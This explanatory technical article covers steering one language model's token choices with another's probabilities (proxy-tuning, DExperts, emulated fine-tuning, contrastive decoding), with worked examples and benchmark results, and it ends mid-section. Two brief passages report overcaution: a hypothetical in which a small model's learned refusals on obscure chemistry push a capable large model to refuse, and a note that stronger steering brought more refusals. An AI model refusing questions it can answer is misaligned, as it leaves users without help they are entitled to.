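# Using a reference model's token likelihoods to steer another model's generation

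## What does it mean for one model to steer another token by token?

Token-by-token steering is a family of methods in which one language model influences the text another is writing, using the probabilities both assign to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being steered is the *generator*, and its weights (the numbers set by training) normally stay unchanged. The other model, the *reference model*, processes the same text at the same time. Methods can use its probabilities to shift the generator's, block a token, choose between finished drafts, or limit how far the generator departs from the reference model. Researchers took up the idea mainly because adapting a small model takes less compute than adapting a large one. Some now also hope that a small model people have reason to trust could restrain a larger one.

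### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) describes as chunks that may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. Together AI, a company that hosts models, puts the usual vocabulary at about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the average English token at three quarters of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

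p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all four changes nothing. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to one of them doubles that word's probability relative to each of the others. Logits are therefore a convenient place for a second model to intervene, because adding to them multiplies the probabilities, and softmax rescales the results to sum to one.

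The software must then pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature, τ, moves between the two. The software divides every logit by τ before the softmax. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while values above 1 flatten the distribution.

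Plain sampling can also produce bad sentences, as Jurafsky and Martin also describe, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of odd tokens. Each is very improbable, but together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. Most systems therefore cut off this tail. One way is a *plausibility cutoff*, α, which excludes any token less than α times as probable as the top token. With α = 0.2, the threshold in the example is 0.088, which excludes "that".

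The chosen token joins the text and the model computes a fresh distribution. After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77 = 0.34. The same rule holds for a text y of any length T, written in answer to a prompt x:

p(y given x) = p(y₁ given x) × p(y₂ given x, y₁) × … × p(y_T given x and all earlier tokens)

Such products shrink quickly: a hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Practitioners therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying, and often divide the sum by length before comparing a long text with a short one. Steering can work at the *token level*, adjusting each next token separately, or at the *sequence level*, judging the whole text at once. The two can disagree even with one model. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy choice, which takes the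 most probable token at each step, can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one.

Language models are trained in stages, and many steering methods exploit the differences between those stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across enormous collections of text, producing a *base*, or untuned, model. Developers then usually train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. A model that has had some of this later training is called *tuned*. When given a question, a tuned model answers it, while a base model may continue the text in some other way.

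### Measuring the distance between two models

In a simple example, only three tokens, A, B and C, are possible at a single generation step. The generator is used alongside two versions of one small model, one from before tuning and one from after, which together form a *reference pair*.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Small tuned model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
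| Small untuned model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The generator favours A by two to one. Tuning has lowered the small model's probability for A, raised it for B and left it unchanged for C. The *log-ratio* measures this change. It is the logarithm of one model's probability for a token (or a text) divided by another's. Dividing the small model's probability after tuning by its probability before gives a log-ratio of ln(0.70 / 0.40) = 0.56 for B, −0.92 for A and zero for C.

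*KL divergence* is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by the first model's probabilities:

KL(P, Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

For the small tuned model measured against the untuned one, the divergence is 0.20 × (−0.92) + 0.70 × 0.56 + 0.10 × 0, or about 0.21. Putting the untuned model first changes it to 0.23. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if P gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under Q.

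None of these quantities shows whether either model is right. That requires measuring *calibration*, how closely stated probabilities match the share of predictions that come true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so calibration is separate from both accuracy and the ability to discriminate. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. A model that gives a hundred answers with a confidence of 0.9 each and gets seventy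 right has an error of 0.2.

For a next token, "right" can mean that this token is the one that came next in real text. Pretraining rewards calibration in that sense, because its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token) is lowest on average when probabilities match frequencies. For an answer to a question, "right" means that the answer is correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were also well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, including models of a billion parameters or fewer, as long as they answered directly without reasoning first. Later training can undo this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction tuning and training on human preferences hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. In a reference pair, the tuned model has the behaviour people want, but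 its probabilities are therefore less trustworthy than the base model's. If B is the better choice in only four of ten situations like the one in the table, the small tuned model's 0.70 is wrong, and the error affects every method that uses that number in some form.

### Where the second model enters

The most direct route is arithmetic on the logits:

steered logit = generator's logit + w × log-ratio of the reference pair

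The multiplier w is the *guidance strength*. At w = 0, the generator's probabilities are unchanged. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) write the same operation as a product. They raise the ratio of tuned to untuned probability to the power w, multiply the generator's probability by the result, and then rescale. At w = 1, the three tokens get 0.60 × 0.40, 0.30 × 1.75 and 0.10 × 1.00. After rescaling, A has 0.28, B 0.61 and C 0.12, so the generator's first choice changes from A to B. Proxy-tuning uses this calculation. Contrastive decoding, a closely related method, subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger one's.

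Dividing by the untuned small model's probabilities isolates what tuning changed. Without this division, multiplying the generator's probabilities by those of the small tuned model would cut C from 0.10 to 0.03, even though tuning left the small model's probability for C unchanged. The division cancels the small model's original tendencies, including those caused by gaps in its knowledge.

A reference model can instead check tokens that have already been proposed. An *acceptance rule* is the formula that decides whether a proposed token stays. If a crude rule required a probability of at least 0.25 from the small tuned model, B would stay and A and C would be rejected. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small guide can reject the generator's candidate, and the generator's next candidate then replaces it. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding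 up generation, has a similar acceptance step but reverses the roles. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in parallel and can reject them.

Selection among candidates does not change the generator's probabilities. The generator writes several complete drafts, the reference model computes a likelihood or a log-ratio for each, and the software keeps the one with the best score. If A and B were the drafts, scoring them with the small tuned model would select B. But B could not be selected if the generator had produced only A and C, however high B's score would have been.

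The remaining possibility is to cap the divergence from a model one trusts. Suppose the rule is that no token may have more than twice the probability that the small tuned model gives it. A must then fall from 0.60 to 0.40 or below, and the surplus goes to the other tokens. A softer version is common in training, and Welleck and colleagues set out its mathematics. One looks for the distribution q that maximises

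average reward − β × KL(q, reference model)

and the solution is the reference model's probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled. A large β keeps q close to the reference model and a small one lets the reward dominate. The penalty makes departures expensive, whereas only a hard cap rules them out. The formula also has a family connection with logit arithmetic: put the generator in the place of the reference model, the pair's log-ratio in the place of the reward, and 1/w in the place of β, and it becomes the steering equation above.

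| Way in | Needed from the generator | Needed from the reference model | Shared vocabulary | Which model settles the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the logits (proxy-tuning, contrastive decoding) | Logits for the full vocabulary | The same, from each model in use | Yes | Neither alone; the combined scores do |
| Accept or reject tokens (speculative decoding, selective guidance) | Proposed tokens, and under some rules their probabilities | A probability or a verdict for each proposal | Usually | The model that checks, though the other may supply the replacement |
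| Choose among candidates | Finished samples only | A likelihood for each text | No | The reference model, within what the generator offers |
| Cap the divergence | Token probabilities, if the cap works token by token | Token probabilities | Yes, for a token-level cap | The generator inside the limit, the reference model at its edge |

Steering token by token requires a shared vocabulary because one can add two models' scores for a token only if both models have that token. Any model can score a finished draft, since the draft is ordinary text that the model can split into its own tokens.

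### Why anyone would do this

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for adjusting a model's output probabilities instead of tuning its weights. Tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a great deal of computation, and only the owner can tune a model whose weights are private. Using output probabilities to steer private models has since become harder. The method assumes logits for the entire vocabulary, but when they tried it on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written response. They therefore tested it only on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

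Access to the leading closed models is now even more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which some smaller models in the family allow but GPT-6 Astra does not. The publisher O'Reilly reported that Anthropic has never provided log probabilities and that Google returns only the top twenty. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, says even those are missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. Outsiders who cannot tune such a model therefore cannot add to its logits either, and can mostly only choose among finished texts. The logit methods are available to people who run open-weight models too large for them to tune, and to the developers of the closed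 models.

Developers are also interested because they can train a small model on carefully vetted data and test it more thoroughly for the same money, and its limited abilities bound the harm it could do by itself. If its probabilities could be used to keep a much more capable model's behaviour acceptable, some of the confidence people have in the small model would carry over to the larger one. Using a less capable model to guide, train or check a more capable one is called *weak-to-strong*. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a guide with 4 million parameters steers models with 3 to 8 billion. They also measured the guide's uncertainty between accepting and rejecting, and it was often close to the maximum, which corresponds to an even split.

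## How does proxy-tuning carry a small model's training over to a large one?

Proxy-tuning leaves the large model as it is and tunes a small one instead. At every step of generation, the software adds to the large model's logits whatever tuning has added to the small model's:

steered logits = generator's logits + (small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

This is the steering equation with w = 1. At each step, logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant, which softmax removes, so the difference in brackets can replace the log-ratio. In the three-token example, where tuning multiplied the small model's probabilities for A, B and C by 0.4, 1.75 and 1.0, steering raised the large model's probability of B from 0.30 to 0.61.

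A guidance strength of w = 2 squares the factors, to 0.16, 3.06 and 1.0, and the resulting probabilities are about 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. C becomes less likely, even though tuning didn't change its probability in the small model, because B now takes up so much of the total. As w rises further, B's probability approaches 1. At high strength, the token with the largest factor becomes the most likely, even if the generator gave it very little probability.

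### Why the difference might transfer

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) justifies the formula by treating tuning as the search described earlier for the distribution q with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty. Here the untuned model is the reference model, and q is a distribution over whole responses.

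Write p for the untuned model's probability of a response and r for its reward. The quantity to maximise is then the average, under q, of r − β ln(q / p), which is the same as

−β × average under q of ln( q / (p × exp(r / β)) )

Let Z be the sum of p × exp(r / β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes p × exp(r / β) a proper distribution, and the expression becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from that distribution. Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical. The best q, which is the tuned model, is therefore

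tuned probability = untuned probability × exp(r / β) / Z

and taking logarithms gives

ln(tuned / untuned) = r / β − ln Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so the log-ratio is the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt that rescaling removes. Mitchell and colleagues call the log-ratio an *implicit reward* because comparing the model before and after tuning recovers a reward even if nobody wrote one down. Later work used the same log-ratio as a training signal.

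Even if its developers tuned the small model by plain imitation of good answers, it is the optimum for some reward r, because one can define r as β times the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned small model's probabilities. The derivation is informative only when the size changes. If someone trained the large model on the same reward with the same β, the ideal result would be the large model's probability times exp(r / β), rescaled. The small pair supplies exp(r / β) up to a constant, so for whole responses the formula gives exactly the model that such training aims at. Raising w to 2 corresponds to halving the penalty β.

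Proxy-tuning assumes that the shift learned at small scale also suits the large model, which isn't always true. Suppose tuning trains a small model to decline questions about obscure chemistry because it usually gets them wrong. The log-ratio will then favour declining, and will push a larger model that could answer correctly to decline as well. Also, nobody can compute Z over all possible responses, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale at each token instead, and the result for whole responses holds only approximately.

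One can also group the three terms as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. For A this gives 0.20 × (0.60 / 0.50) = 0.24, the same as 0.60 × 0.40 in the first grouping. This version resembles contrastive decoding in that the contrast between the untuned models corrects the knowledge of the small tuned model, which supplies the behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place but favours the wrong city. The large untuned model has the facts right but gives much of its probability to the year of birth rather than the place. The combined distribution favours the right city.

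This grouping also suggests a stricter test, in which the combination must beat the small tuned model as well as the untuned large one. Anyone who can use proxy-tuning already has the small tuned model, and running it alone takes much less compute.

### From DExperts to emulated fine-tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *DExperts* as a way to control tone, and used it to keep GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. They tuned one small model (the "expert") on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another (the "anti-expert") on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. They subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by w = 2, and added the result to the logits of GPT-2 Large. They sampled 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts.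 Without steering, 52% of prompts led to at least one continuation that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. Steering with the smallest expert and anti-expert reduced this to 12%.

Sampling from a large non-toxic expert alone only brought the figure down to 46%, so most of the effect came from the contrast. Steering also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25 to 38 with the smallest experts and to 32 with the largest. The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

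Mitchell and colleagues replaced the anti-expert with the untuned version of the same small model, so that the difference between the two would capture everything tuning had changed. They called the method emulated fine-tuning and used it to study which abilities come from pretraining and which from tuning. In the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, they combined large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning, and the reverse, and had GPT-4 judge the responses to 512 prompts. Adding a small model's shift to a large untuned model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness depended more on the scale of tuning.

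GPT-4's judgments about factual errors are open to dispute. On a separate set of 100 responses, they matched human annotators' judgments only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any error. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Because the implicit reward is a separate term, you can also combine several rewards. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then varied how much each one's reward counted during generation, without retraining. Replacing the untuned 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion one improved the whole range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.

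They also pointed out that ratios between very small probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the three-token example had a fourth token, with a probability of 0.01 under the generator and 0.002 under the small tuned model. If the small untuned model gives it 0.001, the steered probability is about 2%. If the untuned model gives it 0.0001, the steered probability is about 19%. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in one small model can therefore give an unlikely token a substantial chance of being chosen.

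Both papers try to keep the added correction from promoting unlikely tokens. Liu, Sap and colleagues keep only the generator's most likely tokens before adding the experts' contribution, so the experts can reorder those tokens but cannot bring back any others. Mitchell and colleagues tried cancelling the large model's correction for tokens outside the small tuned model's likely set. A loose filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but two stricter ones raised them to about 0.35.

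### The Llama 2 experiments

Proxy-tuning uses the same equation as emulated fine-tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu and colleagues tested it on standard benchmarks with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open-weight models. They steered the untuned 13-billion-parameter (13B) and 70B models at w = 1, using the untuned 7B model and its chat-tuned version as the reference pair. The results at 70B were as follows.

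| Benchmark | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems), % correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions), multiple choice, % correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
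| TruthfulQA, open answers, % true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models. The share ranged from about half in arithmetic to more than 100% on open TruthfulQA answers, where the proxy-tuned model outscored the directly tuned one. The average is high in large part because untuned models often fail to address the question at all, and so start with low scores. The gains are smaller when compared with the small tuned model. In arithmetic, the directly tuned 70B model scores 28.8 points higher than the tuned 7B model, while the proxy-tuned 70B model scores 9.0 points higher, a little under a third of that gain.

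The most striking result is on TruthfulQA, where the steered model beat the directly tuned model it was meant to approximate. Its answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8%, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that steering leaves intact. However, direct tuning was an unusually weak baseline on this test, since the 7B chat model also outscored the 70B chat model, 81.3 to 79.6.

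Proxy-tuning did worse on programming. The expert was a 7B version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on code, and scores measured how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests. On CodexEval, a set of Python exercises, the expert alone scored 68.9 and the steered 13B model scored 65.7. On DS-1000, which draws its problems from a programming forum, the scores were 53.6 and 42.8. The steered 70B model beat the expert on CodexEval, by 70.7 to 68.9, but still lost on DS-1000. Liu and colleagues' explanation follows from the second grouping of the formula, in which the large model contributes the difference that extra general pretraining makes. That difference may be of little use to a model that has already specialised.

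Tuning the small model for a single task instead brought the results closer to direct tuning. On trivia questions, the steered 70B model scored 62.7, compared with 63.1 for direct tuning and 55.8 for the small expert. The corresponding arithmetic scores were 53.9, 67.9 and 40.6. The arithmetic training solutions all ended with four hash symbols and the answer. Only the expert was trained on this format, but more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions followed it. Proxy-tuning can therefore make a very unlikely token the most probable one. A strict cutoff like the one in DExperts would protect against noisy ratios, but it could also block such a change.

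Liu and colleagues compared the 13B model's probabilities for its chosen tokens with and without steering, and found that proxy-tuning affected tokens related to reasoning and style more than factual ones. In arithmetic, steering raised the probability of tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, by 0.131 on average, compared with 0.056 for tokens to the right, where only one answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most typically came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

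Mitchell and colleagues compared the steered model with the small tuned one and found that their distributions were close at most tokens and far apart at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the number was one of the places they differed. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that the small pair supplies manner and the large model supplies facts. Because the two distributions were usually close, Mitchell and colleagues could let the small tuned model draft several tokens at a time and use the steered model to check them, which made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the output.

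As Liu and colleagues raised the guidance strength w from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful. Informativeness peaked at w = 0.4 and then declined, perhaps because stronger steering led to more refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about news from after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. They looked for the letters A to D among the five tokens that OpenAI's interface returned, added the small pair's difference in scores to the scores of those letters, and took the highest. They dropped the 1.8% of questions for which none of the letters appeared. The expert was a 7B Llama 2 model further trained on news articles retrieved for these questions, which makes this close to a best case. The expert scored only 37.2% alone, but it raised GPT-3.5 from 54.2% to 56.5%. In the earlier DExperts work, OpenAI's interface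 returned the top 100 tokens, which was enough to write whole continuations with a small GPT-3 model and reduce its toxicity about as much as GPT-2's.

### When the generator is already capable

Untuned Llama 2 models left plenty of room for improvement. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) also tested proxy-tuning with newer models, on 11 classification, question answering and inference datasets. The table gives average accuracy.

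| Small model → large model | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Proxy-tuned | Consistent proxy tuning | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 8B → 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B → 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

In all four cases, proxy-tuning did worse than simply using the fully tuned small model. With Qwen3 it did slightly worse than the large model with no tuning at all. (The Mistral models are the same size, so that pair tests a change of version only.)

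Xie and colleagues blame the small model's training, which rewards the model for being right on its own and doesn't account for the generator to which its shift will later be applied. The three-token example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the generator already had the small tuned model's probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Proxy-tuning would apply the same factors again and raise B's probability to 0.87, well above the 0.70 that training produced. A competent generator is more likely to have made only part of the correction already.

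Consistent proxy tuning, which He and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this mismatch. During training, it adds the large model's logits to the small model's, subtracts those of the untuned small model, and adjusts the small model to make the combined output correct. Accuracy improved for all four pairs, and in three of them the combination now beat the small tuned model by one to two points. However, the large model must process every training example. Xie and colleagues reduced the number of calls to about 1.5% of the original, with almost no loss of accuracy, by fitting a statistical model to a small sample of the large model's logits and using it to predict the rest.

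### Long reasoning

Instruction-following mostly changes how a response begins and how it sounds. A harder test is whether the shift can sustain a way of reasoning over thousands of tokens. Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they check steps, backtrack and try alternatives. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tries to produce this behaviour in a large model not trained for it. Its method, ThinkLogit, is proxy-tuning with a reasoning model as the expert. The generator was Qwen2.5-32B, and the expert was a 1.5B model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The expert's shift can make "Wait" the most likely next word where the generator alone would have continued its current line of reasoning.

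| Benchmark | 1.5B reasoning model | 32B untuned | 32B steered | 32B tuned on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
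| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

The steered model beat both of its components on every benchmark. Its average score was about 7.5 points higher than the untuned generator's, a relative increase of 21.5% and 30% of the gain from full tuning. Its margin over the small model was sometimes negligible. On AIME 2025, it scored 19.2 against the small model's 18.8, a difference of one correct answer in 240, since Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 30 problems.

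A larger expert, a 7B reasoning model, raised the AIME 2024 score considerably, to 35.8. But Zhang and colleagues give no score for the 7B model alone, so it's unclear whether the large generator added anything. They also tried the method on a 32B model that was already a strong reasoner, using a 1.5B expert that scored only 30.0 on the same test. The large model's score rose from 45.8 to 47.5, or four more correct answers out of 240.

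They addressed the mismatch between expert and generator by training the small model further on 10,000 pairs of solutions. In some pairs the generator was right and the expert wrong, in others the reverse, and the training favoured the correct solution. This raised the relative gain to 24.2%. However, the pairs were all mathematical, and the programming score fell from 54.1 with the original expert to 52.4.

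The method was more sensitive to its settings than the TruthfulQA results would suggest. In the paper's first version, Zhang and colleagues reported that halving the guidance strength to 0.5 reduced the AMC score to 36.6, far below the unsteered generator's 57.2. A strength of 1.5 gave 41.9. Changing the strength therefore did not move the output smoothly between the generator's behaviour and the expert's. Steering from the first token led to repetition and an AMC score of 50.9, so they left the first 100 tokens unsteered. Extra length does not explain the gains, because when they forced the generator to keep writing by replacing the end of its answer with "Wait", it wrote even more and scored lower than before.

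The small model's shift carried over a habit of checking, but not everything the large model needed to solve the problems. In two of the failures, checking did not lead to a solution. One problem asked for which numbers of counters the second player wins a game of removing one or four at a time. The steered model correctly worked out that 21 was a win for the player to move, then listed it among the losing positions. This error hid the pattern, and the model fell back on checking positions one by one. In a geometry problem, it set up the right equations but missed the idea that would have solved them, and it rederived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.

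The expert and generator can have different vocabularies if someone first matches each token in one to the most similarly spelled token in the other. With this matching, the same Qwen expert improved models from three other families by as much as 25.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The gain can also be slight. In an intermediate version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's AMC score from 53.8 to 55.8. Generation slowed moderately, from 10.1 tokens a second for the generator alone to 7.6 for their prototype, which ran the three models one after another.

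### Steering with private context instead of training

The two models in a reference pair can be the same model with different prompts. *CoSteer* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, uses a small model on a user's device to personalise the output of a large model in the cloud. The device runs the small model twice at each step, once with the user's private profile and past writing in the prompt and once without. The log-ratio of the two runs' token probabilities measures how the private context changes the small model's predictions. The device adds this log-ratio to the logits it receives from the cloud, picks a token and sends only that token back. The cloud model never receives the profile, but it does receive the personalised text as it is generated.

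The full method repeats the adjustment about 20 times per token, with penalties for moving away from the cloud model's distribution. With a single round, it reduces to the proxy-tuning formula, with a guidance strength equal to the weight on the log-ratio divided by the sum of the penalties.

When a 7B Qwen2.5 model steered a 32B one, GPT-4o's average rating of personalised writing rose from 8.12 to 8.78. Given the private context and working alone, the small model scored 8.62 and the large model scored 8.83. Other pairs did less well. When a 1B Llama model steered an 8B one, the rating for personalisation rose from 7.13 to 7.73, but the overall rating fell from 7.69 to 7.29. The researchers attribute the drop to the small model's preference for brevity. When a 0.6B Qwen3 model steered a 32B one, scores for matching a requested style, such as "concise" or "creative", barely changed.

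The CoSteer paper also compared its method with ordinary proxy-tuning, in which the small model was tuned on personal data. The comparison used a 1.5B and a 7B model. CoSteer scored higher on eight of nine measures of similarity to what the user had written. But applying the private-context difference to the small model itself, without a large model, scored higher than CoSteer on two of the three measures for writing abstracts.

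## What is gained by subtracting a weaker model's preferences?

Proxy-tuning requires a small model that someone has tuned to behave well, whereas contrastive decoding only requires one that is worse than the generator. It uses the small model as an example of what to avoid, favouring tokens to which the generator assigns a higher probability than the small model does. Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) and called the weaker model the *amateur*.

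They started from the repetitive text that language models of different sizes produce when software always looks for the most probable continuation. In their tests, 71% of the four-word sequences that GPT-2 XL wrote this way were repeats, and the much larger GPT-3 Davinci still had a rate of 40%. Small models have such faults more strongly, so a token that appeals more to the small model than to the large one is suspect. The score for each token is the log-ratio of the two:

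score = ln(generator's probability) − ln(amateur's probability)

In one example, the generator put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the passage had already used. It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the amateur gave it far less, so its contrastive score was high. The same pattern holds for whole passages. On Wikipedia text, the average log-probability per token was −0.79 for repetitive text and −3.20 for human text, so ranking by probability alone would put the repetitive text first. The contrastive score reverses the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text.

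### Why the score needs a cutoff

In the three-token example, the generator gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the amateur, a small untuned model, gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Dividing the generator's probabilities by the amateur's gives 1.2, 0.75 and 1.0, so A scores highest. But a stray token with a probability of 0.001 under the generator and 0.00001 under the amateur would have a ratio of 100 and outscore A, even though the generator would almost never choose it. Li and colleagues found a real case in the "1961" example, where the token "NetMessage" scored highest with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the generator and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur.

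The plausibility cutoff removes such tokens before scoring. With α = 0.1 and a top probability of 0.60, a token needs a probability of at least 0.06 to stay in. A, B and C pass, and the stray token does not. The cutoff uses only the generator's probabilities, as does the similar filter in DExperts.

The score also has the opposite fault of penalising easy tokens that are correct. Li and colleagues' tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so its score is almost zero, and a bad continuation would beat it if the stronger model gave that continuation twice the probability the weaker model did. The cutoff helps here too, because when the top token has a probability of 0.99, the threshold is 0.099, and the other tokens have only 0.01 of probability between them.

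This protection depends on the generator being confident. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, describe a question whose clues point to bees. Suppose both models give "Bees" a probability of 0.40, while the generator gives "Invertebrates" 0.10 and the amateur gives it 0.01. Both answers pass the cutoff, but "Invertebrates", the worse answer, is chosen because its generator-to-amateur probability ratio is 10, compared with 1 for "Bees". Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness".

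### Results on open-ended text

Li and colleagues tested the method on news, Wikipedia articles and stories. The generators were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's OPT, the larger with 13 billion. Each generator's amateur was the smallest model in its family, with 100 to 125 million parameters. Each generator continued a passage from its first 32 words, producing 256 tokens. At each step, the search kept the five best partial continuations and extended them.

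The main comparison was with nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. On average across the three kinds of text and two generators, human raters chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, raters preferred nucleus sampling for fluency 49% of the time and contrastive decoding 40%. Without the cutoff, contrastive decoding's score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

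When Li and colleagues tried the method on summarisation, with a small summarisation model as the amateur, the summaries scored lower on the usual measure of word overlap than those from a plain search for the most probable text. They explain that in such tasks the most probable output is already good under both models, so subtracting the amateur's preferences removes something useful.

It's also doubtful that reducing repetition requires a second model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su had helped to develop. Contrastive search uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representations are too similar to those of earlier tokens. Four raters judged texts for 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search by about two to one in all three domains. MAUVE scores favoured contrastive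 decoding, and this disagreement with the human raters weakens the part of Li and colleagues' case that relies on automatic metrics.

### Adding a strength, and testing on reasoning

Li and colleagues' score discards the generator's own ranking once a token has passed the cutoff. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep that ranking and add the contrast to it:

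steered logit = (1 + w) × generator's logit − w × amateur's logit

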